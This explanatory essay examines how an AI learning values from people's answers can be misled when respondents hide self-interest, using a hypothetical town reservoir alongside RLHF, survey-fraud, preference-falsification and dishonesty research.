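# Eliciting true preferences from people who may conceal self-interest

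## What does it mean to learn someone's values by asking?

Elicitation means finding out what people prefer by asking them questions or offering them choices. Economists, pollsters and psychologists have long practised it, and it is now also used to train artificial intelligence. An AI that acts for people needs some account of what they want, but nobody has managed to write one as a set of rules. The alternative is value learning, in which the AI infers what people value from evidence. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on an online forum, Daniel Dewey proposed a version in 2011 in which the agent is given many candidate goals, each with a probability that changes with experience. People's answers to questions are an obvious source of evidence, but people sometimes have reasons to answer falsely, such as to hide a selfish motive.

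In a hypothetical town, 1,000 households share one reservoir. An AI decides how much water to release and how much to hold for a dry summer. To set the reserve well, it needs to know how many households would take more than their share. So it asks each household whether it would take £1,000 worth of extra water if no one could ever find out.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 households would take the water, but only 100 say so when asked. The 900 that answer no include 600 that would leave the water alone and 300 that would take it. The AI has only their answers, so it can't distinguish the two groups.

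### Preference, value and self-interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation in which an agent ranks X above Y. This definition doesn't require preferences to be selfish, since people also rank outcomes by what happens to others, by their views on justice, or by loyalty to a tradition. Self-interest is the part of the ranking that depends on what the outcome brings to the household. A household in the town may want the £1,000 and still prefer, all things considered, to leave the water where it is. The 400 are the households in which the desire for the money prevails once secrecy is certain.

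"Value" is harder to define. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) use it to mean, roughly, whatever makes people choose one option over another, after correction by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. By that definition, a household can prefer to take the water even if taking it goes against its values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this habit "preferentist" and object that a ranking loses most of the meaning of a value. The reservoir question elicits only a ranking, and a household that ranks leaving the water above taking it might think of taking it as theft, as unneighbourly, or as too much bother.

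### Defection

Taking the water is an example of defection: a private gain, at the expense of others, in an arrangement that works only if most people refrain. Suppose that every £1,000 of extra water does £1,500 of damage to the supply, and that all households bear the damage equally. With only two households on the reservoir, the outcomes look like this:

| | B leaves the water | B takes the water |
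|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the water** | A £0, B £0 | A −£750, B +£250 |
| **A takes the water** | A +£250, B −£750 | A −£500, B −£500 |

If B leaves the water, A gains £250 by taking it and nothing by leaving it. If B takes it, A loses £500 by taking it too and £750 by leaving it. A therefore does better by taking the water whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If each household looks after itself, both lose £500, when both could have lost nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it in 1950 for the RAND Corporation. The sums can vary as long as their order stays the same: defecting alone pays best, followed by joint restraint, joint defection and restraint alone.

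A larger group makes the temptation stronger. Among 1,000 households, each taker bears only £1.50 of the damage it does, so it gains £998.50 from taking. If 400 take, the damage comes to £600 per household, so the takers end up £400 ahead and everyone else £600 behind. If all 1,000 take, each loses £500. Economists call this many-player relative of the dilemma the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin about herdsmen on a shared pasture.

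### Kinds of query

The AI could ask directly, "Does your own supply matter more to you than your neighbours'?" This question is easy to ask, but it encourages a quick, general answer. Irving and Askell suspected that people would often answer more accurately if the question also gave them an argument to weigh.

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two outcomes and says which is better. People often find this easier than giving a score out of ten, and an AI can gather thousands of these judgments quickly.

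The reservoir question is hypothetical, so the AI can ask about perfect secrecy without having to provide it. To answer, the household must predict its own conduct, which is a different task from reporting a preference.

Another method is to offer a choice with real stakes. The AI leaves a valve unmetered, or seems to, and waits to see who opens it. Economists call preferences inferred from choices like this revealed preferences. A household loses nothing by writing a false "no" on a form, but it gives up £1,000 worth of water if it leaves the valve shut to look good. However, the method is expensive, it covers only choices that someone can set up, and in this case it requires tricking the household into believing that no one is watching while the AI watches.

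Philosophers disagree about what a spoken answer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings. The answer may be a piece of behaviour, like opening a valve, or a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. An AI that assumes the second reading will take the answer of 900 at face value.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for training an AI on human comparisons. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score the clips in a way that matched these choices. This kind of network is called a reward model, and it predicts how highly people would rate an output or outcome. The AI then practised whatever raised its score. About an hour of human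 time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The link between scores and picks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(a person picks A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

How often people pick A depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, they pick A half the time; when A is ahead by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and when it is ahead by 3, 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Training starts with the recorded picks and searches for the scores that make them most likely.

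Now let A be leaving the water and B be taking it. Honest answers from the town would split 600 to 400, giving a fitted gap of ln(600/400), or 0.41. The answers the AI received split 900 to 100, giving a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. The formula fits those answers perfectly, and nobody could tell from the fit that 300 households said the opposite of what they would do.

The formula allows for one kind of error, in which people pick the worse option fairly often when two options are close and rarely when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues added a flat 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random answers move any result towards an even split, so in the town they would turn 600 honest noes into about 590. Concealment instead raised the number to 900. Correcting for random error then makes the estimate less accurate. An AI that assumes 100 of the 1,000 answers are random, 50 each way,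 will subtract them and find 850 noes among the 900 that remain. It will then estimate that about 56 households in 1,000 would take the water, compared with 100 from the raw answers and a true figure of 400.

Treating wrong answers as random mistakes was reasonable for video games, since a contractor comparing two clips of Pong has nothing to hide. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) put the rate of labeling mistakes at between 5% and 10%, treated them as random, and found that they did little harm in most games, though a good deal in Montezuma's Revenge. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates human teachers who are noisy, give more weight to the end of a clip, or occasionally hit the wrong key, but none who shade their answers to look good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe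 models that give each annotator a reliability number and treat an unreliable person's answers as closer to random. But a household that conceals its self-interest consistently shifts its answers towards what seems respectable.

One can write that tilt as a bonus added to the respectable option. In the town the bonus is 2.20 − 0.41, or 1.79, and the AI sees only the total, 2.20. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general result about tilts of this form. Its examples are preferences for familiar formats or concise answers, which people fall back on when they aren't paying attention. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a tilt exactly, and whenever the tilt outweighs the real difference, the scores put the options in the wrong order. The same algebra applies to a tilt toward respectable answers. If 600 households had wanted to take the water and half of them had hidden it,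 the AI would have counted 700 noes and ranked the town's preferences backwards.

Even if everyone were honest, the standard formula would still be a problem because it assumes that all respondents share one underlying set of scores. It therefore treats a 600–400 split as 1,000 noisy measurements of one shared, slight preference, when the town contains two groups that want different things.

### Four reasons why an answer can mislead

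The 300 misleading noes need not have the same cause, and what would put one right may do nothing for another.

Some households know they would take the water but say they wouldn't, perhaps to keep their neighbours' good opinion or to avoid a meter. This is concealment, a deliberate misreport that hides self-interest. The remedy is to change the consequences of answering, either by protecting people who admit to self-interest or by rewarding honest answers.

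Others deceive themselves about their own restraint. They already give what they believe is the honest answer, so anonymity and money won't make it more accurate. Better evidence has to come from another source, such as what they did in the last drought.

A household may also have no settled preference because it has never thought about the matter, and may make up an answer when asked at the door. This isn't strictly a misreport, because the household had no earlier preference to misreport. Time to think may help. If it doesn't, it is better for the AI to record that the household had no view than to press for one.

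The last possibility is that the household misunderstood. It may have taken "extra water" to mean the unused part of its own allowance, or assumed that "no one" did not include the AI. Irving and Askell saw a similar problem in an informal trial where two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge. The judge picked the expert who was lying because the judge had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next trial the judge could ask questions throughout, and that fixed the problem. The remedy is to use plain wording and let the household ask questions, which takes little enough effort to try before anything else.

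An observer sees the same "no" in all four cases. An AI that always assumes concealment will spend some of its budget for confidentiality and payments on households that only misread the form.

### The 2019 proposal and practice in 2026

Irving and Askell argued early on that value learning needed research on people as well as on algorithms. They started from a plan to ask humans a large number of questions, train a model on the answers and have an AI act on the model. They wrote that if people answered reliably, only technical uncertainties would remain. But they gave reasons to expect unreliable answers: people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and cannot think through very large problems, and the right answer sometimes depends on a community's customs. They suggested aiming for the answer a person would give without those limits, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much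 time to think as they wanted.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" called for experiments in which people played every part, including that of the AI, partly because no machine in 2019 could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Machines can now do this, but the argument for studying the people who answer never depended on that limitation. However, the paper's list of reasons why people's answers may be unreliable omits the respondent who knows the answer and conceals it. Unlimited time to think would not make him more willing to share it.

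In 2026, human comparisons are only one part of AI training. In the standard sequence Liu and colleagues describe, a language model first imitates good examples, then people compare pairs of its responses, and then a reward model fitted to those comparisons guides further training. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the AI directly from the comparisons, though the best known, direct preference optimization, still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. In mathematics and coding, automatic checkers can often replace human judges. In other areas, other AI models now do much of the judging, sometimes using written principles. Anthropic says the constitution it wrote for its model Claude plays a crucial role in training.

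Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that after this substitution, the preferences in the finished system trace back to whatever did the labeling, no longer to a sample of people. Rawat also stresses that developers never just passively observe human feedback, since labelers may be inattentive or strategic. A model's judgment may be a fair proxy for a person's on tone or helpfulness, but the reservoir is a harder case. An AI could learn from a written principle that secret taking is wrong, but no principle contains the number 400, and no automatic checker can look it up.

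## Why would people hide their self-interest?

Suppose all 300 misleading "no" answers in the town are deliberate. A household might conceal its self-interest to get a more favorable decision from the AI, to avoid punishment or loss of trust, or to keep a good opinion of itself.

### Steering the outcome

People may hide their preferences because the AI will act on their answers. A household that expects to get a meter if it says yes has a reason to say no, even if it doesn't care what anyone thinks of it.

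People already manage what algorithms learn about them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and tested it on 750 people. They promised half the participants personalised recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People who heard that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly tracked listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjust their behaviour in this way on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like so that the algorithm won't send them too many like them.

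In the model behind the experiment, a naive user does whatever is most enjoyable now, while a strategic user chooses the behaviour with the best total result over all rounds. With only one round, the two behave identically. An AI that will run the reservoir for years gives people much more reason to be strategic than a one-off survey does. But these listeners mostly wanted the algorithm to serve their tastes better, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who want to hide something from an algorithm.

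Steering needn't be selfish either. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The sums were only $1 to $6, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who knew their choices would train an AI refused unfair splits more often, whether or not they stood to benefit from the trained AI. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. They still tended to reject them, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. A household in the town might likewise say no because it wants the AI to learn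 that neighbours don't steal from each other.

### Punishment and self-image

Researchers can sometimes check survey answers against the facts, and Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2012) collect the results of several checks in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*. In face-to-face interviews, 75% of people who had committed benefit fraud denied it. The figure was 54% for drink-driving, 42.5% for a criminal conviction and 32% for bankruptcy. The town's rate of denial, 300 out of 400, is the same as the rate for benefit fraud. The comparison is loose because those people were hiding something they had done, while the households are hiding something they would do. The households therefore risk less by admitting it, but they can also lie more safely because no record could contradict them.

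People can also hide their self-interest from themselves. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which 3,190 participants split money with five anonymous partners, then were offered a bonus for recalling how much they had given on average. In four of the experiments, participants also stated what they thought was a fair amount to give. Those who fell short of their own standard remembered being more generous than they had been. Those who met it showed no such bias, even if their standard was low. The bias disappeared when the experimenters dictated the choices and told people they weren't responsible for them. Its size was moderate in one laboratory experiment, at about half a standard deviation, and smaller in an online one that paid more strictly for accuracy.

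Someone who misremembers in this way is deceiving himself. But a household may also lie consciously to keep thinking well of itself, because it would have to hear itself say yes. *Moral hypocrisy* (Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz, 2014) found that people would let a supposedly fair coin decide who got the money only if they could fudge the result, so they probably had some idea of what they were doing.

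### When does a household admit it?

Leave self-image aside for a moment. Let B be what a would-be taker gains if the AI serves it according to its real preference, p the chance, as the household sees it, that its answer gets out, and C what it loses if that happens. It admits to being a taker only if

B > p × C

Suppose the AI will sell extra water at a fair price to any household that says yes, and this offer is worth £40 to one household. If its answer gets out, the neighbours will stop lending it tools and minding its children, a loss it values at £800. The household breaks even if the chance of a leak is 40/800, or 5%. If it thinks the chance is 2%, its expected loss is £16 and it says yes, but at 10% the expected loss is £80 and it says no.

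£40 is a generous figure. Suppose the AI makes no such offer and uses the answers only to set the town's reserve. Suppose also that a reserve based on the true count of 400 takers would be worth £20 more to each household than one based on 100. One honest answer adds only one of the 300 missing takers, so the household that gives it gains about 7p. For that gain, honesty is worth the risk only if the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 12,000.

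B can also be negative. Suppose a yes brings a meter along with the £40 offer, so the household can no longer take water unseen. If it thinks it would otherwise have a one in ten chance of taking £1,000 worth, the meter costs it about £100 on average, and an honest yes leaves it about £60 worse off even if no neighbour hears about it.

### Why defection is harder to admit than a taste

A household might hide that it would take the water, because admitting this would give its neighbours a reason to treat it differently. Telling the town that it prefers a lawn to a vegetable patch carries no such risk.

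In the example of two households sharing one reservoir, many people will pass up a £250 gain from taking if they expect the other household to pass it up too. If A expects restraint from B and is wrong, A loses £750. If A learns in advance that B is a taker, A can cut that loss to £500 by taking as well. B's admission then turns B's own £250 gain into a £500 loss. It also hurts B in arrangements that have nothing to do with water, since anyone deciding whether to share a car or a shed with B also wants to know whether B will show restraint. Carlson and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people prefer partners who appear committed to moral rules.

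The wording of the reservoir question makes this worse. A yes means that the household would take the water *if no one could ever find out*, so it casts doubt on every good deed the neighbours have seen. Ten years of visible restraint is no longer much reassurance, because a household that holds back only when watched would have the same record. (How far people's conduct does change under observation is a matter for experiment.)

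Households are also told that the imagined taking would be secret, but not whether their answers would be. A careful household will notice that it is being asked to tell the body that controls the valves, in writing, about something it would do only in secret.

So the AI's promises affect the household's answer. A promise of confidentiality changes p if the household believes it. But the AI itself will still see the answer, so the household also needs to know what the AI will do with it. A promise not to fit meters changes B. If the AI changed either promise between one year's survey and the next, the number of yeses could change even if no household had changed its mind about the water.

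The two promises can also conflict. The safest promise the AI could make is to look only at the town's total and delete the individual answers. The household would then have little to fear from telling the truth, but honesty would again be worth only 7p to it.

### What can the AI infer from a no?

Suppose the AI already knows that 40% of households are would-be takers and wants to know which ones. Assume that everyone who would leave the water says no, and let h be the share of takers who also say no. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a household is a taker, given that it said no, is

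P(taker | no) = 0.4h / (0.4h + 0.6)

| Share of takers who say no | Noes out of 1,000 | Chance that a no comes from a taker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0% |
| Half | 800 | 0.2/0.8 = 25% |
| Three-quarters (the town) | 900 | 0.3/0.9 = 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.4/1 = 40% |

If every taker says no, the AI's estimate that a household is a taker stays at 40%. If half of them say no, a no lowers the estimate to 25%. In the town, a no lowers it only to 33%, so after 1,000 questions the AI has learned rather little about 900 of the households.

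In practice the AI doesn't have the 40% figure either. It sees only 100 yeses, which is the number of takers multiplied by the share of them who admit it. It would see the same 100 yeses in a town with 100 takers who are all honest, a town with 200 takers of whom half are honest, or a town where all 1,000 households are takers and a tenth admit it. As long as nobody says yes falsely, there are at least 100 takers, but the answers don't show how many more there are.

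One could borrow a rate of denial from the surveys that Diekmann and colleagues list. The rate for bankruptcy, 32%, implies about 147 takers in the town, and the rate for benefit fraud implies 400. The right reserve depends heavily on which rate is the better guide, and one cannot tell that from the town's answers.

### How silence spreads

So far each household has made its decision alone, with a fixed cost of exposure. The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory in which that cost depends on what everyone else is saying. A person's private preference, in Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, is the position they would take in a secret ballot. Their public preference is the one they convey to others. Preference falsification is conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. Kuran writes the payoff from declaring y when one privately prefers x as

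V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputation a person gets from being known to hold y. N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The formula leaves out the declaration's effect on the outcome, because one declaration among so many barely changes it. The same reasoning gave 7p as the value of an honest answer.

R, the reward for publicly taking a side, grows with the number of people who take it. Each dissenter who keeps quiet therefore makes the dissenting side look smaller, which gives the next person less reason to speak candidly. In one of Kuran's worked examples, nobody opposes the government in public, and this remains stable as long as people expect public opposition to stay below 20%. If they come to expect more than that, each new dissenter draws in others until everyone publicly supports the opposition. In another example, a fifth of the population wants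 the opposition's whole programme, but nobody says so.

Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Two years earlier, most politically important Iranians had rushed to join the party he founded, and many later said they had resented it. Even Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Then the Shah loosened his control of the press and wavered over using force, while people saw from Khomeini's strikes and demonstrations how many others were willing to oppose the regime. The Shah left the country in January 1979. Kuran made a similar argument about Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chances of an uprising.

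The theory explains why so many well-informed people were wrong about Iran. The number of Iranians who had been hiding their views is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from what they said afterwards. Kuran points out that after a revolution it is prudent for people to claim they lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, so some of those accounts may themselves be preference falsification, hiding earlier support for the old order.

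In the town, the households answer the AI privately, so they influence each other mainly through what it publishes, and publishing the raw count would help keep that count wrong. Suppose the AI announces that 10% would take the water. Each of the 300 concealers learns that takers appear to be rare, and the cost of being known as one stays at £800. If the AI could announce the true 40%, being known as one of 400 takers might cost only £300. A household that sees a 10% chance of a leak would then have an expected cost of £30 instead of £80. That is less than the £40 it stands to gain, so it would say yes next time.

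Rasmusen (1996), reviewing Kuran's later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, objects that the theory neglects people's wish to influence the decision. In a small group, a single speech or vote may settle the matter, and people may exaggerate or play down their views to change the result, even if doing so hurts their reputation. Whether Kuran or Rasmusen is right about the town depends on how the AI uses the answers. If the AI looks only at the total, a household can ignore its own influence, as Kuran assumes, but if the AI decides household by household who gets a meter, each household's answer determines whether it gets one. Economists have proved results about which decision rules can be manipulated in this way.

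### Reasons to admit it, and to exaggerate it

If reputation and material gain were all that mattered, even fewer people would admit to anything. A quarter of the people who had committed benefit fraud said so to an interviewer's face, and it is hard to see what they gained by it. Kuran's integrity term offers one explanation, which is that lying about what one wants is unpleasant in itself. If L is that cost, the rule becomes

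B + L > p × C

The household facing a 10% chance of a leak and an £80 expected cost will now tell the truth if it would pay more than £40 to avoid lying. Kuran assumes this distaste for lying and doesn't measure it, though it would explain why some of the Shah's supporters stood by him at great risk even after he had fallen. Rasmusen is doubtful, since many people have no wish to express themselves at all. People probably differ a lot in L, and the town's 100 honest takers may be the ones with the highest L. If so, they don't represent takers in general, and an AI that studied them to learn about the other 300 would be misled.

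Some people may instead claim to be more selfish than they are. In *The norm of self-interest*, Miller (2001) argues that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest is and ought to be a powerful motive, so people act and speak as though they care more about material self-interest than they do. Someone who gives up money to help a neighbour may offer a selfish reason for it to avoid looking naive. In *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, Ylikoski describes the belief in self-interest as self-fulfilling, in that people behave selfishly because they think others expect them to.

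Part of this is well supported. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered replications of two studies by Miller and Rebecca Ratner, and again found that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. This doesn't show how often people misdescribe themselves, or whether they would do so about something as close to theft as the reservoir. The norm seems more likely to matter for questions about taxes or pay, where looking after oneself is respectable.

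Even a small effect would matter, though. Suppose 60 of the 600 households that would leave the water say yes so as not to seem soft. The AI now counts 160 yeses, but only 100 are true, so it can no longer treat a yes as proof that a household would take the water. If it had somehow learned that only one in four takers admits it and multiplied the yeses by four to correct for concealment, it would estimate 640 takers in a town that has 400.

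## How differently do people act when they are observed?

The 300 households that hide their self-interest are fictional. Psychologists can find out how many real people behave like them by giving people one choice that others will see and another that nobody can check, then comparing what they choose.

### Batson's coin

*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) describes the best-known experiments of this kind, run by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Each participant had to assign one task to himself and another to an anonymous partner. One task came with a chance to win raffle tickets and the other with nothing. The participant could take the better task, give it to the partner, or flip a coin. About half chose to flip the coin, which they did in private, and about 90% of them then took the better task.

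No single participant gives himself away here, because anyone may win a coin toss. But a fair coin would have given the better task to only about half of them. Suppose that everyone who won the toss took the better task, and let q be the share of losers who took it anyway. Then

0.5 + 0.5q = 0.9

and q is 0.8. Of every 100 people who flipped, about 50 won, 40 lost and cheated, and 10 lost and handed over the better task. The experimenter knows that there are about 40 cheats among the 90 who took it, but can't name one of them.

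With a coin, everyone knows the honest figure beforehand. The reservoir survey has no benchmark like this.

The 90% is only nine people out of ten. A fair coin gives nine or more wins in ten about 1% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but the estimate that 80% of losers cheated is very rough. Dong and colleagues ran three larger versions online, in which participants could choose five minutes of arithmetic, choose twenty minutes, or leave it to chance. The last column applies the formula above to their results.

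| Study | Source of chance | Left it to chance | Of those, took the short task | Implied share of losers who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (218 people) | Own coin | 46% | 68% | 37% |
| 2 (326 people) | Computer | 72% | 88% | 76% |
| 3 (607 people) | Own coin | 40% | 69% | 39% |

People cheated about twice as often when a computer supplied the random result, even though they had more reason to fear that someone would check. Each study had its own participants, so the difference may have some other cause.

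Many people in these studies did not hide their self-interest. In study 1, 98 people openly gave themselves the short task, while about 19 cheated to get it. In study 3, the figures were 321 and about 47. The cheats outnumbered the openly selfish only in study 2, by about 88 to 72. Fifteen minutes of arithmetic is a small burden to put on a stranger, so people may be more open about it than about a decision that affects their neighbours' water.

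Before the choice, the experimenters made some participants feel morally superior, either by having them recall a time when they behaved better than someone else or by giving them fake results from a personality test. These people were less likely to take the short task openly, especially (in studies 1 and 2) if they had said that being a moral person mattered to them. But those who left it to chance, where others could not see them cheat, cheated as often as anyone else. If an AI asked households how much fairness matters to them, their answers might likewise be a poor guide to how they act when unobserved. Dong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 111 studies in which such statements predicted what people said about their own moral behaviour better than they predicted what observers recorded.

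### Lying about coins and dice

Economists use a simpler task than Batson's, with no partner to consider. People flip a coin in private and receive money if they report heads. In another version, they roll a die, and the payment rises with the number they report. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty, including many of both types, with about 44,000 choices in total.

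In the coin tasks, 66% of people reported a win, where honest reporting would give about 50%. That means about 31% of the losers lied. With a six-sided die paying $1 a point, people claimed $4.24 on average, where honest reporting would give about $3.50. Always claiming a six would have paid $6, so people took about 30% of the extra money they could have gained by lying.

The average reported die roll alone can't show whether a few people lied a lot or many lied a little. Gerlach and colleagues estimate the share of liars by counting reports of the lowest number. Nobody gains by pretending to have rolled a 1, so everyone who reports a 1 presumably rolled it. A fair die gives a 1 about 17% of the time, so if only 8% of people report it, roughly half of those who rolled it must have claimed a higher number. Across the die-roll experiments, this method gives a liar rate of 52%, which is an upper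 limit because people who roll a 1 have the most to gain by lying. Many liars evidently don't claim the maximum, and report a 2 as a 4, for example, instead of a 6.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, reached a similar estimate from 90 studies. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the payoff was 500 times larger. A purely self-interested person would give up nothing, since nobody could catch the lie. Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

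The wish to be seen as honest can affect what people report even when nobody else sees the coin. If 66% report heads and only 50% threw heads, then about a quarter of the reported wins are lies, and anyone who claims a win comes under some suspicion. Someone who reports tails gives up the money but protects his reputation, because he is clearly telling the truth. Gerlach and colleagues cite studies in which people lie even less when the experimenter can see the true result.

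The town's AI could use the same method. Suppose it asks every household to toss a coin and takes £40 off the bill of each one that reports heads, without checking. If 650 of the 1,000 households claim the discount, about 150 of the roughly 500 that threw tails have lied, or 30%, which is close to the laboratory average. This would measure how readily the town's households lie for £40. It wouldn't count the households that take their neighbours' water, since a household might lie about a coin toss but not take water.

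These results are also hard to apply to the reservoir question because the desire for a good reputation has a different effect there. In the coin task, reporting tails makes a person look both honest and unselfish, so that desire encourages honesty. In the town, a taker who tells the truth looks honest but selfish, and one who lies looks unselfish, so the same desire discourages honesty. This may help explain why only about 31% of losers lie about a coin, while 75% of people who had committed benefit fraud denied it to an interviewer.

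A lie about a coin toss has no obvious victim. In sender–receiver games, one person advises another which of two options to choose, and gains if the other follows bad advice. About 51% of advisers lied, compared with about 30% in the coin tasks. The games differ in other ways too, but people evidently don't become reliably honest just because a lie would hurt someone.

People tend to think others behave worse than they actually do. In one research programme, they overestimated others' dishonesty by 14 percentage points. If the designer of the town's AI overestimated the share of takers by the same amount, he would plan for 540 takers instead of 400 and hold back more water than the town needs.

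People may also answer differently because an AI is asking. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine than when they reported to a human. The effect on the town's answers is hard to predict, because a household might find it easier to lie to a machine or might feel less ashamed to tell it the truth.

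### Fraud and publication bias

The blog Data Colada published evidence that led to allegations of data fraud in research on dishonesty, and the journals *PNAS* and *Psychological Science* have retracted articles in the field. Another problem is publication bias, where striking results are more likely than dull ones to be published. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of it in almost all their measures.

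*The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examines 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had pooled. About 69% of the tests were statistically significant. From the pattern of the significant results, Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, would be significant. If the significant studies were repeated exactly, an estimated 38% would be significant again, with a plausible range of 26% to 49%. Of the 61 articles with more than one test, 11 had results too good to be true, meaning that their test statistics varied less than chance should allow.

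Publication bias damages some findings more than others. Most of the tests Bartoš examined concern what makes people cheat more or less, and a researcher who finds no difference may struggle to publish. A study can measure the average level of cheating without finding a difference. When Gerlach and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the average for coin tasks barely changed, though their separate estimate of the share of liars fell. The average for die-roll tasks also fell, and the average for puzzle tasks, in which people grade their own work, fell a lot.

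Bartoš objects that the measure they used hides some traces of publication bias, so their corrections may be too small. It still seems reasonable to accept that some people lie in private and that they leave most of the available money unclaimed. Claims about which nudge or setting makes people honest deserve much less trust. There is also no single rate of lying to apply to a new case, since in some experiments everyone cheated as much as they could, and in others people claimed less than an honest group would be expected to.

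### Good deeds and an audience

Research on moral licensing suggests that observation may do more than make people behave better, so an AI may not be able to correct for it just by assuming that everyone is somewhat more selfish than they look. Moral licensing occurs when someone does a good deed and then behaves worse than someone who hasn't done one, as if the good deed had earned them some slack.

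In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by how visible the participants' behaviour was. They measured moral licensing as the gap in later behaviour between people who had done a good deed and people who hadn't, in standard deviations. A positive number means the good deed led to worse behaviour afterwards.

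| Who could see the participant? | Licensing effect | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others nearby, not watching directly | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Someone watching directly | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues argue that licensing is a way of managing a reputation. Once people have shown others that they are decent, they can behave a little less well without losing their good name, which is easier than behaving perfectly all the time. Psychologists have usually explained licensing through self-image instead, saying that people prove to themselves that they are good and then relax. If that were the whole explanation, an audience should make little difference.

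The evidence from direct observation, which matters most here, is thin. Only 11 of the effects, from 546 people, came from experiments with direct observation, and the corrected estimate of 0.51 has a plausible range from 0 to 0.79. The comparison is also between different experiments, which may have varied in other ways. A better test would randomly assign people to act with or without an audience.

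If the reputation account is right, how people act when watched depends partly on what the audience already knows about them. In the town, a household that has just told the AI about its large donation to a drought fund might feel freer to admit that it would take the water. This is a guess, because the pooled experiments mostly measured behaviors such as donating, cheating and hiring, but the AI could easily test it by changing the order of its questions.

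### Refusing money to train a machine

The AI in the town watches people, but it also learns from what they do and acts on what it has learned. In a series of experiments with the ultimatum game, Treiman, Ho and Kool studied what difference this makes.

Each experiment in their 2023 paper took about six minutes online. Participants played 24 rounds in which a partner, either another person or an AI, proposed how to split $10. The participant's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the experimenters counted anything up to $3 as unfair. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of their earnings from that round.

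In Experiment 1, 110 people knew that their choices would train an AI, and 103 knew nothing about any training. The first group expected to meet that AI in a later session, where bonuses would be larger. They refused more unfair offers than the second group, but accepted fair offers about as often. Whether the offers came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

A fairer AI would have paid these trainers more in the later session, so they may have refused unfair offers only to earn more later. To test this, experiment 2 added a group of 107 people whose AI would face only other participants. They refused unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who were training an AI for their own later use, and both groups refused more than the 101 people in the control group. The trainers also refused some offers that counted as fair, apparently because more of them refused $4.

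In a 2024 paper reporting five experiments, researchers invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before continued to refuse unfair offers more often. The researchers concluded that the behaviour had become a habit. If so, a training task can change the behaviour that the AI is supposed to learn from.

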